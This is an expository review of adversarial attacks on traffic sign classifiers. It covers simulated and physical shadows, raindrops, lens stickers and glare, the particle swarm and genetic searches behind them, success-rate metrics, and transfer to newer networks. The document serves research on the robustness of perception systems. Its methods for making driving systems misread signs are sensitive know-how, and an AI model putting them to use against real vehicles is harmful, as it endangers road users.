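# Shadows, raindrops and glare as adversarial attacks on traffic sign classifiers

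## How a traffic sign classifier works and how attacks on it are measured

Traffic sign recognition is the part of a driver-assistance or self-driving system that finds road signs in camera images and uses a classifier to identify them. The classifier is nearly always a deep neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers tune the weights on labelled pictures until the network's output agrees with the labels. These networks make few errors on clear pictures but far more when something disturbs the picture, even something as ordinary as a shadow across the sign, water drops in front of the lens, or a patch of sunlight or glare. Drivers can usually still read the sign in these conditions.

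Research on such errors belongs to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them while a person still reads them correctly. The literature uses the term for quite different situations, including some with no attacker. A shadow may fall on a sign by chance. An optimiser may add a simulated shadow to a stored image and move it until the model's label changes. Or an experimenter may reproduce the optimiser's shadow position in front of a real camera. A high error rate with simulated shadows is weak evidence about how often chance shadows cause errors, and no evidence that a reproduced shadow will fool the classifier on a real camera's images.

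### From camera frame to label

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records a frame in which the sign may be only a few dozen pixels across. A detector, usually a separate network, finds the sign and puts a box around it. Software crops the frame to that box and resizes the crop to the fixed dimensions that the classifier accepts. For this image x, the classifier returns a score f_i(x) for each class i of sign on its list, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Researchers usually call that score the model's confidence, although it need not match the real probability that the label is correct.

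A car need not act on a single label. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) expected a vehicle to classify only every so many frames and take a majority vote among the results before acting. A disturbance that changes the label in a single frame would then have no effect. Most experiments on shadows, drops and light nevertheless test only how the classifier labels a cropped image, and a person does the detector's job of finding the sign. In the outdoor test in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, for example, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame of the video.

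### The datasets and the two standard classifiers

Nearly all the sign images come from three public collections. LISA contains 47 classes of US road sign, but some classes have many pictures and others very few, so researchers keep only the most common ones. Eykholt and colleagues used 17 classes, and most later work uses 16. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 classes. Tsinghua-Tencent 100K (TT-100K) contains Chinese signs, and *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used 45 classes of them.

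Eykholt and colleagues also built the two classifiers used for most of the results. LISA-CNN is small, with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick out local patterns, and a final layer that combines their output into scores. It labelled 91% of the LISA test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, a publicly available design that combines patterns at several scales, reached 95.7% on its own test set. The team had no German stop sign for its physical experiments, so it replaced the German stop signs in the data, including the test set, with American ones from LISA.

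Zhong and colleagues kept both designs and reported much higher accuracies on clean images, 99.63% for LISA-CNN and 99.00% for GTSRB-CNN. They also removed pictures in which the sign was very dark or already in shadow. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of an added shadow, but their figures therefore apply to signs that were well lit to begin with.

Studies have reused the same two networks, which makes their results easier to compare. *RFLA* (2023), a study of reflected light, tested both on 200 stop sign images. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, August 2026) still generated its attacks against them. Reusing them also raises the worry that the errors are peculiar to two small, dated models.

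MohajerAnsari and colleagues partly tested whether newer networks share this weakness. They generated shadow and light images against the old classifiers, then tested the same images, unchanged, on four larger networks trained only on clean pictures. These networks correctly classified 96.0% to 99.5% of clean GTSRB images, but only 56.7% to 71.1% of the shadow images and 71.1% to 75.8% of the light images. Because the images were made to fool the old classifiers, a search aimed directly at the newer networks would probably lower their accuracy further. The weakness clearly extends beyond the two old models, though the exact percentages measured on them do not apply to other networks.

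### What an attacker knows and wants

Yan and Yin (2025) define the usual terms in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit label for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change each score. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. These may be the full list of scores, which lets the attacker tell whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding, or only the winning label, which gives the attacker much less information.

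Without access to the model's gradients, an attacker has to search by trial and error. Each image the attacker submits to the model is one query, and the number of queries is the usual measure of how much effort an attack takes. The shadow attack of Zhong and colleagues, for example, uses a particle swarm search that tries different shadow positions and keeps those that lower the score of the correct class.

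The older mathematical definition of an adversarial example does not suit shadows and raindrops. It takes a clean image x₀ and admits any altered image x̃ that satisfies ‖x̃ − x₀‖_p ≤ ε, where the left side measures the size of the change and ε is a small limit. With p = ∞, for example, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A shadow that darkens a large part of a sign exceeds any such limit, yet it hardly affects how a person reads the sign. Work on natural disturbances therefore drops the limit and requires only that the altered image look like something that occurs outdoors. As a result, there is no common scale for comparing how large a disturbance each attack was allowed.

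In a digital test, software draws the disturbance into the image, while in a physical test a camera photographs a real shadow, drop or light. The natural baseline for both is to place the disturbance at random. Without that baseline, researchers cannot tell whether the chosen position caused the errors or whether an equally dark shadow in any position would have caused them.

### Attack success rate

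The attack success rate is the share of tested images that the attack causes to be misclassified. The classifier gets some images wrong even without an attack, so researchers have to decide how to count those images.

Take an invented test set of 1,000 images on which a classifier is right 910 times and wrong 90 times. A strong attack now changes the label of 819 of the 910. If only images that the classifier first got right count, the success rate is 819/910, or 90%. If all images count, and the 90 old errors remain errors, the rate is (819 + 90)/1,000, or 90.9%. The difference is trivial here. It is far from trivial when the attack is weak:

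| Invented attack | Labels changed, out of 910 correct | Rate over images first classified correctly | Rate over all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 819 | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Weak | 91 | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| No effect | 0 | 0.0% | 9.0% |

In the last row, an attack that does nothing still scores 9% on the second rate. In general, the second rate exceeds the first by e(w − r), where e is the share of images misclassified before the attack, w is the share of those images that remain misclassified after it, and r is the first rate. The gap therefore cannot exceed e.

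Eykholt and colleagues used the stricter count. They compared each attacked photograph with a clean one from the same distance and angle, and counted a success only if the classifier had labelled the clean one correctly. Zhong and colleagues divided by all the images in the test set. Their classifiers misclassified at most 1% of clean images, so the choice of count can shift their digital results by no more than about one percentage point. It would matter more for a mild disturbance, or for a less accurate classifier such as the original LISA-CNN, which had 91% accuracy.

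The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In one experiment, Eykholt and colleagues altered the arrow on a right-turn sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. LISA-CNN returned the intended wrong label, a stop sign, in 11 of the photographs, a targeted success rate of 73.33%. In the other four it returned some other wrong label, so the untargeted success rate, which counts any wrong label, was 100%.

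Cropping also affects the measured success rate. When the same team cropped every image by hand, one of its sticker designs reached a targeted success rate of 100% against LISA-CNN and 80% against GTSRB-CNN in stationary tests. With partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the average targeted rates were 70% and 60%. The untargeted rates stayed at 90% and 100%, so with imprecise cropping the classifiers chose the attacker's intended label less often but still rarely identified the sign correctly.

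Tests on video also require choosing how to count success across frames, and percentages based on different choices are not directly comparable. Zhong and colleagues reported the percentage of frames misclassified as the camera approached the sign. Liu and colleagues moved a wet pane of glass in front of a camera for five seconds per image and counted a success if at least one frame was misclassified. At 30 frames per second, five seconds is 150 frames, so an image with a single misclassified frame would be a full success by the second method and a rate of 0.7% by the first. Majority voting across the frames would discard that error.

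### Making a disturbance survive the camera

A disturbance that fools a classifier in a stored image may fail when someone photographs that image. Earlier studies had found this repeatedly, and *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) attributed it to shifts in viewpoint, lighting and camera noise. The search for a disturbance had fitted it to one exact arrangement of pixels, which the camera never reproduces.

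Their remedy was expectation over transformation: optimise the disturbance over many simulated distances, angles and exposures at once. In the ordinary white-box case the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that maximises log P(y | x′), the log-probability the model assigns to the wrong class y. Athalye and colleagues instead maximised

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))],

where t is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen range, E is the average over such draws, d measures how different the altered and the original object look after the transformation, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack. At each step the program draws a fresh batch of transformations, applies them, averages the results and adjusts x′ to raise the average. A change that works from only one angle contributes little and tends to drop out.

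To test the method, the team 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. The attack worked less often on a printed baseball, which was labelled espresso, as intended, in 59 photographs and baseball in 10. Making an attack work across a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible disturbance. The result also depends on how well the simulated transformations cover the conditions a camera encounters. Eykholt and colleagues doubted that synthetic transformations could capture every physical effect, so they also used real photographs of signs under varied conditions.

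The same idea can be used in a black-box search. Zhong and colleagues averaged the correct class's score over the shadowed image and ten copies with randomly varied blur, brightness, perspective and shadow darkness. Each candidate position therefore requires eleven model evaluations, compared with one in a purely digital search.

### From stickers to natural-looking disturbances

Eykholt and colleagues made road signs the standard test object for physical attacks. They computed black and white stickers for a stop sign, shaped to resemble graffiti or abstract art so that passers-by would ignore them. In a drive-by test, they filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph. LISA-CNN classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames, and GTSRB-CNN gave the label targeted in its own attack in 87.5%.

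Zhong and colleagues pointed out that somebody must reach the sign to attach a sticker, and that a printer cannot reproduce every colour in the computed pattern. Other groups had already turned to laser beams and projectors, which need no contact, but a projected pattern on a road sign is conspicuous. Shadows avoid both sets of drawbacks. *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to simulated sunlight, headlights and flashlights, and *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examined shadows, light patches and obstructions together in digital tests. Etim and Szefer studied objects that cover part of the sign, using software to paste leaves (*Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, 2024) and patches of snow (*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*,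 2025) onto five sign images. LISA-CNN mislabelled 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf and 43 of the 45 combinations of sign and snow.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) sorts physical attacks by method, into optical patterns and alterations of the object itself. For shadows, drops and glare, a more useful distinction is where the disturbance occurs between the sign and the sensor. A shadow or a light patch changes the appearance of the sign, so every passing camera records it, and it stays in roughly the same place on the sign as the car approaches. Drops and camera glare alter the light after it leaves the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) did this with a dotted sticker on the lens, which required no tampering with any object, and *AdvRain* (2023) replaced the dots with imitation raindrops. A drop on the lens affects only one car, and it stays in the same place in the frame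 while the sign grows and moves across the image. A drop that covers the critical part of a sign at forty metres may well miss the sign altogether at twenty.

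## Shadows cast on the sign

Trees, poles and buildings cast shadows on road signs on sunny days. According to *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022), which proposes a defence based on threshold maps, shadows had been a concern in traffic sign recognition for some time before Zhong and colleagues used them in an attack. Their attack uses a formula to draw a plausible shadow in a photograph and searches for a position where the shadow changes the classifier's label.

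### A formula for a shadow

A digital photograph normally stores the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel, and a shadow lowers all three. Zhong and colleagues converted each image to the LAB colour space, which describes a pixel by its lightness (L) and two colour channels, one from green to red (A) and the other from blue to yellow (B). Following research on removing shadows from photographs, they assumed that a shadow changes only the illumination. They therefore modelled a shadow by multiplying L by a factor k below 1, called the shadow coefficient, and leaving A and B unchanged.

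The simulated shadow is a triangle P. A mask M marks the pixels that belong to the sign, and the shadow darkens only pixels that lie in both. For the pixel in row i and column j, the new lightness is

L′(i, j) = k · L(i, j) if (i, j) lies in P ∩ M, and L′(i, j) = L(i, j) otherwise.

Software then converts the image back to red, green and blue and passes it to the classifier. Someone has to define the mask for every image. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024), which applied the attack to Street View photographs, describes this as a limitation of the method.

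Image software often stores L on an 8-bit scale from 0 to 255. If the pale background of a speed limit sign has an L of 200 and a black digit has an L of 40, a shadow with k = 0.43 lowers them to 86 and about 17. The gap shrinks from 160 to 69, but a person can still read the digit easily. Because L tracks perceived lightness and not the physical amount of light, the shaded background reflects only about 15% as much light as before, rather than 43%, by the standard LAB formula.

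The value 0.43 comes from 400 training images from the SBU Shadow dataset, a collection of photographs with the shadows marked. Zhong and colleagues compared pixel values inside and outside the shadows. On average, shaded areas had 0.43 times the L value of unshaded areas, 0.99 times the A value and 0.90 times the B value. The A and B ratios also varied little from image to image, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07. The team took this as support for changing L alone. They tried two other colour spaces, YUV and HSL, and found that LAB fitted best.

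The B ratio of 0.90 shows a small colour shift that the formula leaves out. The shift probably comes from blue skylight, which still reaches shaded areas. The formula also gives the shadow a sharp edge and the same k throughout, whereas a real shadow has a soft edge that is wider the further the object casting it is from the sign. These are modest simplifications for a sign that fills a few dozen pixels. The formula does not apply to bright patches, for which Hsiao and colleagues built a separate simulation.

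A more serious problem is that 0.43 is an average over many kinds of scene, not a measurement of road signs. The coefficient depends on the light source, the geometry of the scene, the material of the object and the camera, and it varied widely even within the 400 images. To account for this, Zhong and colleagues repeated the attack in the digital tests at twelve values of k from 0.20 to 0.70. Before a physical test, they measured k from a trial shadow cast on the sign.

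### Searching for the triangle

Once k is fixed, three corners with two coordinates each determine the shadow. The search therefore has six numbers to adjust. Its aim is to find the set of corners V that minimises

f_true(S(x, P_V, M, k)),

where S is the shadow-drawing procedure above, x is the clean image, and f_true is the classifier's confidence in the correct class. The search stops as soon as some other class has the highest score.

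Trying every triangle would take far too long, because there are about 178 million ways to choose three pixels as corners in a 32-by-32-pixel image. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) used images of this size from the 16-class version of LISA that Zhong and colleagues had prepared, in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*.

Black-box attacks commonly get around this by estimating gradients. The attacker nudges each number slightly, submits the altered image, and uses the change in the score to work out which way to move. Zhong and colleagues tried this method, called zeroth-order optimisation, but the estimated gradients kept exploding or vanishing. They thought this was probably because the corners can sit only at whole-pixel positions and every pixel is either inside the shadow or outside it. A very small nudge therefore changes no pixels,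 and the estimated gradient is zero. A slightly larger one may darken a whole row of pixels at once, which makes the estimate jump.

They turned to particle swarm optimisation, a method that takes its idea from the way flocks of birds search for food. The swarm is a set of candidate triangles, or particles, each with a current position u (its six coordinates) and a velocity v. In the standard form of the method, each round updates every particle by

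v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − u) + c₂r₂(g − u), followed by u ← u + v.

Here p is the best position this particle has found so far and g is the best any particle has found, where "best" means the lowest confidence in the correct class. The constants w, c₁ and c₂ set how strongly the particle keeps its course, returns towards its own best position and moves towards the swarm's. The random numbers r₁ and r₂, drawn afresh each time, keep the particles from all following the same path. The method needs no gradient because it only compares confidence scores, but an attacker who sees only the predicted label could not run it in this form.

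A swarm can also gather around a triangle that lowers the score of the correct class without changing the label. When that happened, Zhong and colleagues started again with a new random swarm, up to five runs in all. A single run had a success rate of 95.91% against LISA-CNN and 87.76% against GTSRB-CNN. Five runs raised the rates to 98.36% and 90.74%, and a hundred runs to only 99.18% and 93.22%. Nearly 7% of the German signs withstood even a hundred runs, and for many of them there may be no triangle of that darkness that works.

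### Results on stored images

In the main digital test, Zhong and colleagues attacked every image left after the removal of dark signs, meaning those with an average L below 120. At k = 0.43 the attack succeeded on 98.23% of the LISA images and 90.47% of the GTSRB images. The rates fell as the shadow became fainter:

| Shadow coefficient k | LISA-CNN: success rate | LISA-CNN: average queries | GTSRB-CNN: success rate | GTSRB-CNN: average queries |
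|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100.00% | 26.6 | 97.37% | 98.3 |
| 0.30 | 99.73% | 38.4 | 95.14% | 112.8 |
| 0.43 | 98.23% | 91.2 | 90.47% | 126.8 |
| 0.50 | 96.04% | 137.0 | 87.15% | 155.9 |
| 0.60 | 88.81% | 195.9 | 80.36% | 232.0 |
| 0.70 | 72.71% | 293.4 | 66.73% | 343.4 |

The last row is perhaps the most worrying. At k = 0.70, the pale background in the example above would still reflect about 42% of its original light, yet the search found a successful triangle for about two thirds of the German signs and nearly three quarters of the American ones.

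The low query averages cover only the images on which the attack succeeded, so they leave out failed attempts, which use up all five runs. This can make a harder task look easier. Between k = 0.65 and k = 0.70, the average for LISA-CNN fell from 306.7 to 293.4 although the success rate dropped by ten points, presumably because the most resistant images were no longer counted. The paper does not give the swarm size, so readers cannot work out from it how many queries a failed attempt takes.

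In a separate experiment, triangles were nearly as effective as more complicated shapes on LISA, succeeding on 97.95% of images compared with 99.59% for a nine-sided polygon. The polygon helped more on GTSRB, where it raised the success rate from 90.80% to 97.59% and eliminated about three quarters of the failed attacks. Zhong and colleagues kept the triangle because a many-sided shadow looks unnatural, takes more computation, and is harder to produce with a real object.

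The results for a triangle with five runs differ by less than half a percentage point across the three experiments on either dataset, apparently because each search starts from random positions. So differences that small between attacks of this kind mean little.

The digital results lack a baseline, because Zhong and colleagues did not report how often a randomly placed shadow of the same darkness fools the classifiers. They did generate random shadows, but used them to retrain the classifiers. Nor can this rate be inferred from the average of 91 queries. If nearly every sign needed about that many, random shadows would rarely succeed. But the average could be the same if most signs were misclassified within the first few random triangles and a minority took hundreds of queries, and random shadows would then be a serious problem in themselves.

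The question is harder to answer because the filter on dark images removed photographs that already had a natural shadow on the sign. Testing the two classifiers on those photographs could have shown directly how they handle such shadows.

### Real shadows outdoors and indoors

For the physical tests, Zhong and colleagues used expectation over transformation in their search. They also varied k, because the real shadow's darkness might differ from the value measured beforehand.

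They then added a stage against majority voting. An attack that produces a different wrong label in every frame could lose a vote to the correct label, even if the correct label appears in only a minority of frames. So once the search had found a shadow that caused some wrong label w, the team ran the swarm again to maximise

E[f_w(t(x_adv))],

the average confidence in w over the random transformations t of the shadowed image x_adv. The attacker takes whichever wrong label the search has produced and makes it more stable.

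The outdoor test used one American 25 mph speed limit sign, with a piece of cardboard casting the shadow in sunlight. The camera recorded 220 frames as it moved towards the sign. The classifier was wrong in every frame. In 211 of them (95.91%), it labelled the sign a 35 mph speed limit, so a majority vote over the frames would also have returned 35 mph.

The indoor tests took place in a dark stairwell, with a flashlight in place of the sun. A person filmed four speed limit signs while walking towards them, giving 100 frames for each sign. The classifier misread the 25 mph and 30 mph signs in every frame, mostly as 35 mph (88% and 93% of frames respectively). It also misread the 45 mph sign in every frame, usually as a warning of a traffic signal ahead (76%) and sometimes as a pedestrian crossing. It misread the 35 mph sign in 95% of frames, and called it a 30 mph sign in 71%.

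These tests show that the effect can survive a real lens, real light and a changing distance, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would. The 220 outdoor frames all come from one approach to one sign under one shadow, so they amount to a single trial. All five signs were American speed limit signs and all the labels were LISA classes, so the physical tests did not involve GTSRB-CNN, the more resistant of the two networks. Zhong and colleagues reported no comparison video of the same sign with a shadow in another position. They also drew the boxes in the outdoor frames by hand, so the test could not show whether a detector would have missed the shadowed sign or cropped it less neatly.

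### A shadow that moves with the sun

The shadow of a fixed object moves across a sign during the day. Zhong and colleagues pointed out that such a shadow might be harmless for most of the day and cause an error only around a particular time. They examined this in simulation, using eight German speed limit signs from GTSRB.

The simulation placed each sign upright at a latitude of 45 degrees, facing south, with the shading object one metre in front of it. The team calculated the sun's height and direction at 8:30 in the morning and worked out where the object had to be to cast the desired shadow. They then kept the object still, recalculated the shadow for every second from 8:25 to 8:35, and ran the classifier on each image.

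The classifier misread all eight signs around the chosen time, for periods ranging from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In the example that the paper describes in detail, it read a 30 km/h sign correctly until 8:28:07, then misread it as 80 km/h for about two minutes and as 20 km/h for another 45 seconds. It read the sign correctly again from 8:30:52.

That duration gives a rough idea of how precisely the shadow must be placed. Near an equinox, at that hour and latitude, the shadow of an object one metre away moves about 5 cm across the sign in 165 seconds. A German speed limit sign is typically 60 cm wide, so the error disappeared after the shadow had moved less than a tenth of the sign's width. Zhong and colleagues expected the error to return at the same time on later days if the weather held. But the sun's path changes with the season, and near the equinoxes this would shift the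 same shadow by roughly 3 cm a day. The error would probably return for only a few days, though it could keep returning for longer around midsummer or midwinter, when the path changes slowly.

The simulation also suggests that ordinary shadows could cause brief errors without an attacker, since the shadow of a branch or a lamp post moves through many positions every sunny day and some of them may be harmful. How often this happens is unknown, because Zhong and colleagues started from a position that the search had already found to be harmful.

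### What the attack requires

The attack needs one strong light source. In dim or overcast conditions a shadow barely darkens the sign, so k approaches 1 and the success rate falls, as in the lower rows of the table above. Several light sources also weaken the shadow, because each one lights the area that another leaves dark. In the stairwell, a flashlight was the only light on the signs. On a street at night, lamps and headlights would light the sign too and make the flashlight's shadow fainter.

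The attacker also cannot choose which wrong label the classifier gives. Zhong and colleagues suspected that shadows are too limited for this because they all change the image in much the same way, by darkening it. Eykholt and colleagues could produce a chosen label with stickers because their optimiser was free to combine black and white areas. In the outdoor shadow test, the resulting label was a speed limit 10 mph too high. In the stairwell, the classifier labelled the 35 mph sign as 30 mph, an error that would at worst slow a car down.

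The search also needs a picture of the particular sign and access to the confidence scores of the classifier under attack, both largely taken for granted in the experiments. An outsider would seldom have access to those scores in a commercial car. The practical alternative is to find a shadow that fools another classifier and hope that it also fools the one in the car.

### Tests on newer classifiers

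Whether these results carry over matters even more because LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN may be unusually easy to fool. Pavlitska and colleagues found both of these older designs significantly easier to fool than general-purpose image networks, though they tested printed patterns on signs, not shadows. When they moved a camera towards printed copies of an altered stop sign, the attack succeeded every time against LISA-CNN. Against the GTSRB-CNN design, trained on the same American signs, it succeeded 52% of the time with a subtle pattern and 61% with a conspicuous one. It never succeeded against a network with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to shift, rotate and rescale the image before classifying it.

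Khan and colleagues, whose digital tests did include shadows, also found that networks with spatial transformers were the most resistant to attacks, particularly to changes in illumination. But a spatial transformer does not guarantee resistance. When Pavlitska and colleagues trained their spatial transformer network on German signs, the conspicuous pattern fooled it every time.

Two studies ran the shadow attack on more recent classifiers. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) tested two image classifiers and six vision-language models, which take an image and a written prompt and answer in words. The prompt was "Identify this traffic sign." Without further training, the vision-language models identified at most 31% of clean signs correctly, so the team fine-tuned them on GTSRB images without shadows. The 2026 study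 by MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and two vision transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

| Study | Classifier | Signs | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shadowed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | YOLOv5-cls | GTSRB | 94.9% | 55.8% |
| 2025 | ViT-small | GTSRB | 96.2% | 23.1% |
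| 2025 | Six fine-tuned vision-language models | GTSRB | 88.2–99.1% | 79.1–91.1% |
| 2026 | ResNet-18 | GTSRB | 96.0% | 61.4% |
| 2026 | ResNet-34 | GTSRB | 96.1% | 56.7% |
| 2026 | Swin-T | GTSRB | 99.5% | 71.1% |
| 2026 | ViT-B/16 | GTSRB | 99.0% | 68.1% |
| 2026 | ResNet-18 | LISA | 99.3% | 61.6% |
| 2026 | ResNet-34 | LISA | 98.6% | 58.4% |
| 2026 | Swin-T | LISA | 98.7% | 60.5% |
| 2026 | ViT-B/16 | LISA | 98.9% | 60.2% |

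The team made the shadows to fool the two older networks, so the 2026 figures show fairly directly how well the attack carries over to newer ones. Across both datasets, the newer networks misclassified 29% to 43% of the shadowed signs. An attacker without access to the target network would therefore succeed less than half as often as Zhong and colleagues did against the original networks, but would still cause errors on a large share of signs. Transformers misclassified fewer of the German signs than convolutional networks did, but had no clear advantage with the American ones.

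The 2025 figures are harder to interpret because the paper does not state which model the shadows were meant to fool. If the team searched for shadows separately against each classifier, the vision-language models withstood a direct attack. If it used one set of shadows against all of them, the vision-language models may have done well partly because they differ so much from the classifier used in the search.

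Both papers report how standard defences change accuracy, but at least one of their tables probably contains an error. For five of the six defences in the 2025 table, the change for ViT-small on shadowed images matches the change for Swin-T in the 2026 table to two decimal places. Different networks are unlikely to produce these matches by coincidence. ViT-small's very low accuracy, 23.1%, needs an independent check before anyone builds on it.

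Neither study reported accuracy under randomly placed shadows, so the missing baseline is missing for the newer classifiers as well.

### One shadow for a whole approach

In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) looked for a single shadow that would fool a classifier in many frames, since a shadow hardly moves on a sign as a car approaches. GTSRB suits this because its images come in 30-frame sequences, each showing one real sign from a moving car. The team set aside 15% of the 1,306 sequences for the attack. Their classifier, GTSRB-CNN, classified 97.3% of the clean test data correctly.

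They used the same LAB darkening as Zhong and colleagues, with a softened edge and added motion blur, but their search chose the shadow's darkness as well as its shape. Their limits on darkness correspond to a k between 0.3 and 0.9. They used a genetic algorithm instead of a swarm. It keeps the better half of a set of candidate shadows, combines and randomly alters them to produce new ones, and repeats. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier misread at least a set number of the 30 frames.

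With triangles, the search made GTSRB-CNN misclassify at least 17 of the 30 frames in 65.7% of the sequences, at least 27 in 50.6%, and at least 29 in 40.4%. A shadow that has to work over most of an approach is evidently harder to find than one that has to work in a single picture. Zhong and colleagues succeeded on about 90% of German signs in single pictures, though the comparison is only approximate because the search method and the range of darkness differ. Even so, in about two thirds of the sequences, the correct label would not have won a majority in a vote over the 30 frames.

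The rates rose when the team made the search favour shadows that changed an attention map as well as the label. The map came from a separate vision transformer, trained by a method called DINO, and showed the image regions that the transformer weighted most heavily. Triangular shadows then reached 84.2% at the threshold of 17 frames and 52.3% at 29 frames, while four-sided shadows reached 87.5% and 56.9%.

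This test was entirely digital, and its treatment of distance is questionable. The software cropped every frame to the sign and enlarged it to the same size, but the simulated shadow grew from one frame to the next, in one example from 60% of its final size to 100%. A real shadow stays the same size relative to the sign as the car approaches. Keeping the simulated shadow fixed to the sign would be more realistic and might make the search easier, because one well-placed triangle would then cover the same part of the sign in every frame.

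## Raindrops on the lens or windscreen

Unlike a shadow on a sign, a raindrop on the lens or windscreen stays in front of the camera as the car approaches the sign. Researchers have simulated such drops in two main ways. *AdvRain* draws blurred shapes onto a photograph and searches for the positions that cause the most errors. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs of real drops to add similar drops to other pictures. They also filmed sign images through wet glass. That test provides the most direct evidence of how real water affects sign classifiers, but the way they counted errors makes the result hard to interpret.

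### What a drop does to the picture

A drop on glass acts as a small, strongly curved lens. It shows a tiny upside-down view of a wide stretch of the scene instead of whatever is directly behind it. A driving camera focuses on the distance, while the drop is usually only centimetres away, so the camera records this view as a blur. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey that covers cameras at railway crossings, also describes parts of the image going out of focus when drops settle on a lens.

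Light from each point on a distant sign reaches the camera as a beam as wide as the aperture, the opening through which light enters. A raindrop wider than the aperture could intercept the whole beam and hide the sign, but a smaller drop lets some of the light past. For example, a 2 mm drop on the windscreen 5 cm in front of a 3 mm aperture can intercept at most (2/3)², or about 44%, of the beam. The rest forms a sharp but fainter image of the sign, over which the drop spreads blurred light from the sky and the road.

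The blur is also much larger than a distant sign. In this example it spans (2 + 3)/50 = 0.1 radians, or nearly 6 degrees, while a sign 60 cm wide spans less than 1 degree at 40 metres. The blur from one drop could therefore cover the whole sign until the sign was about 6 metres away. Most of the experiments below scatter many small drops over a picture that the object largely fills. Those drops can blur one part of the object and leave the rest sharp, which a drop on a windscreen could hardly do to a distant sign.

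*Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes falling raindrops as typically 1 to 2 mm across and so fast that a camera usually records them as streaks. These streaks change from one frame to the next, whereas a drop on the glass can stay in place until a wiper, the wind or its own weight moves it. The drop can therefore affect many frames in a row, in which case a majority vote over those frames offers less protection.

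### Earlier attacks with streaks, dots and pixels

Zhai and colleagues simulated falling rain with a program that scatters bright dots over an empty image, shifts them step by step in one direction and adds up the copies. This blurs the dots into streaks, as moving drops blur while a camera's shutter is open. The program then adds the streaks to the photograph. The attack uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the strength of the dots and the direction and brightness of the streaks, within limits meant to keep the rain realistic.

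Unlike Zhong and colleagues in their work on shadows, this team included a baseline, which was ordinary simulated rain with streaks covering the same area. The test used 1,000 general photographs, not traffic signs. At the heavier of two settings, ordinary rain had a success rate of 45.5% against the Inception v3 network and optimised rain had 98.6%, but the search had used that network's own gradients. Against three other networks, optimised rain succeeded on 50.1% to 62.5% of images and ordinary rain on 41.6% to 44.0%. Rain alone therefore accounted for most of the errors when the attacker had no access to the network, and optimisation added fairly few.

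Zhai and colleagues also tried this with real water. They sprinkled it from a watering can in front of a camera and used an electric fan to match the direction the search had found. They showed example images in which the water fooled an object detector, but gave no success rate.

*Adversarial camera stickers* moved the disturbance from the air to the lens. The team stuck small opaque dots on a lens, and the camera recorded them as translucent blurs. Below a certain size, a smaller dot gave a fainter blur and not a smaller one, because the aperture then largely determines how wide the blur is. The team described the effect of a dot on each pixel x as

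x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · γ,

where γ is the colour of the dot and α its opacity, which is highest at the centre and fades outwards. They photographed 50 printed dots to find realistic values for the size, opacity and fading. Only then did they search for the positions and colours that would fool a classifier, so the search could use only dots that a printer and a lens could actually produce.

They tested the printed stickers by filming a stop sign from various angles and distances, with 1,000 frames for each sticker. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs that has a single class for all street signs. With one sticker, it labelled the sign correctly in 194 frames and gave the intended wrong label, "guitar pick", in 605. With another, it was correct in 222 frames. The team reported no video of the same sign without a sticker, and on stored images the classifier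 recognised only 64% of street signs before the attack. The test shows that a pattern on a real lens can make a classifier give a chosen label, but it doesn't show that the pattern can make a sign classifier confuse one sign with another.

*fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022), the first of these attacks to imitate water on the lens, is much cruder. It uses light grey pixels to copy patterns seen in photographs taken through wet lenses, with five-pixel crosses for clusters of drops and vertical lines for trickles. The same pattern goes on every image. The attack requires only the image size and makes no queries, but the attacker has to get into the camera's software to insert the pattern.

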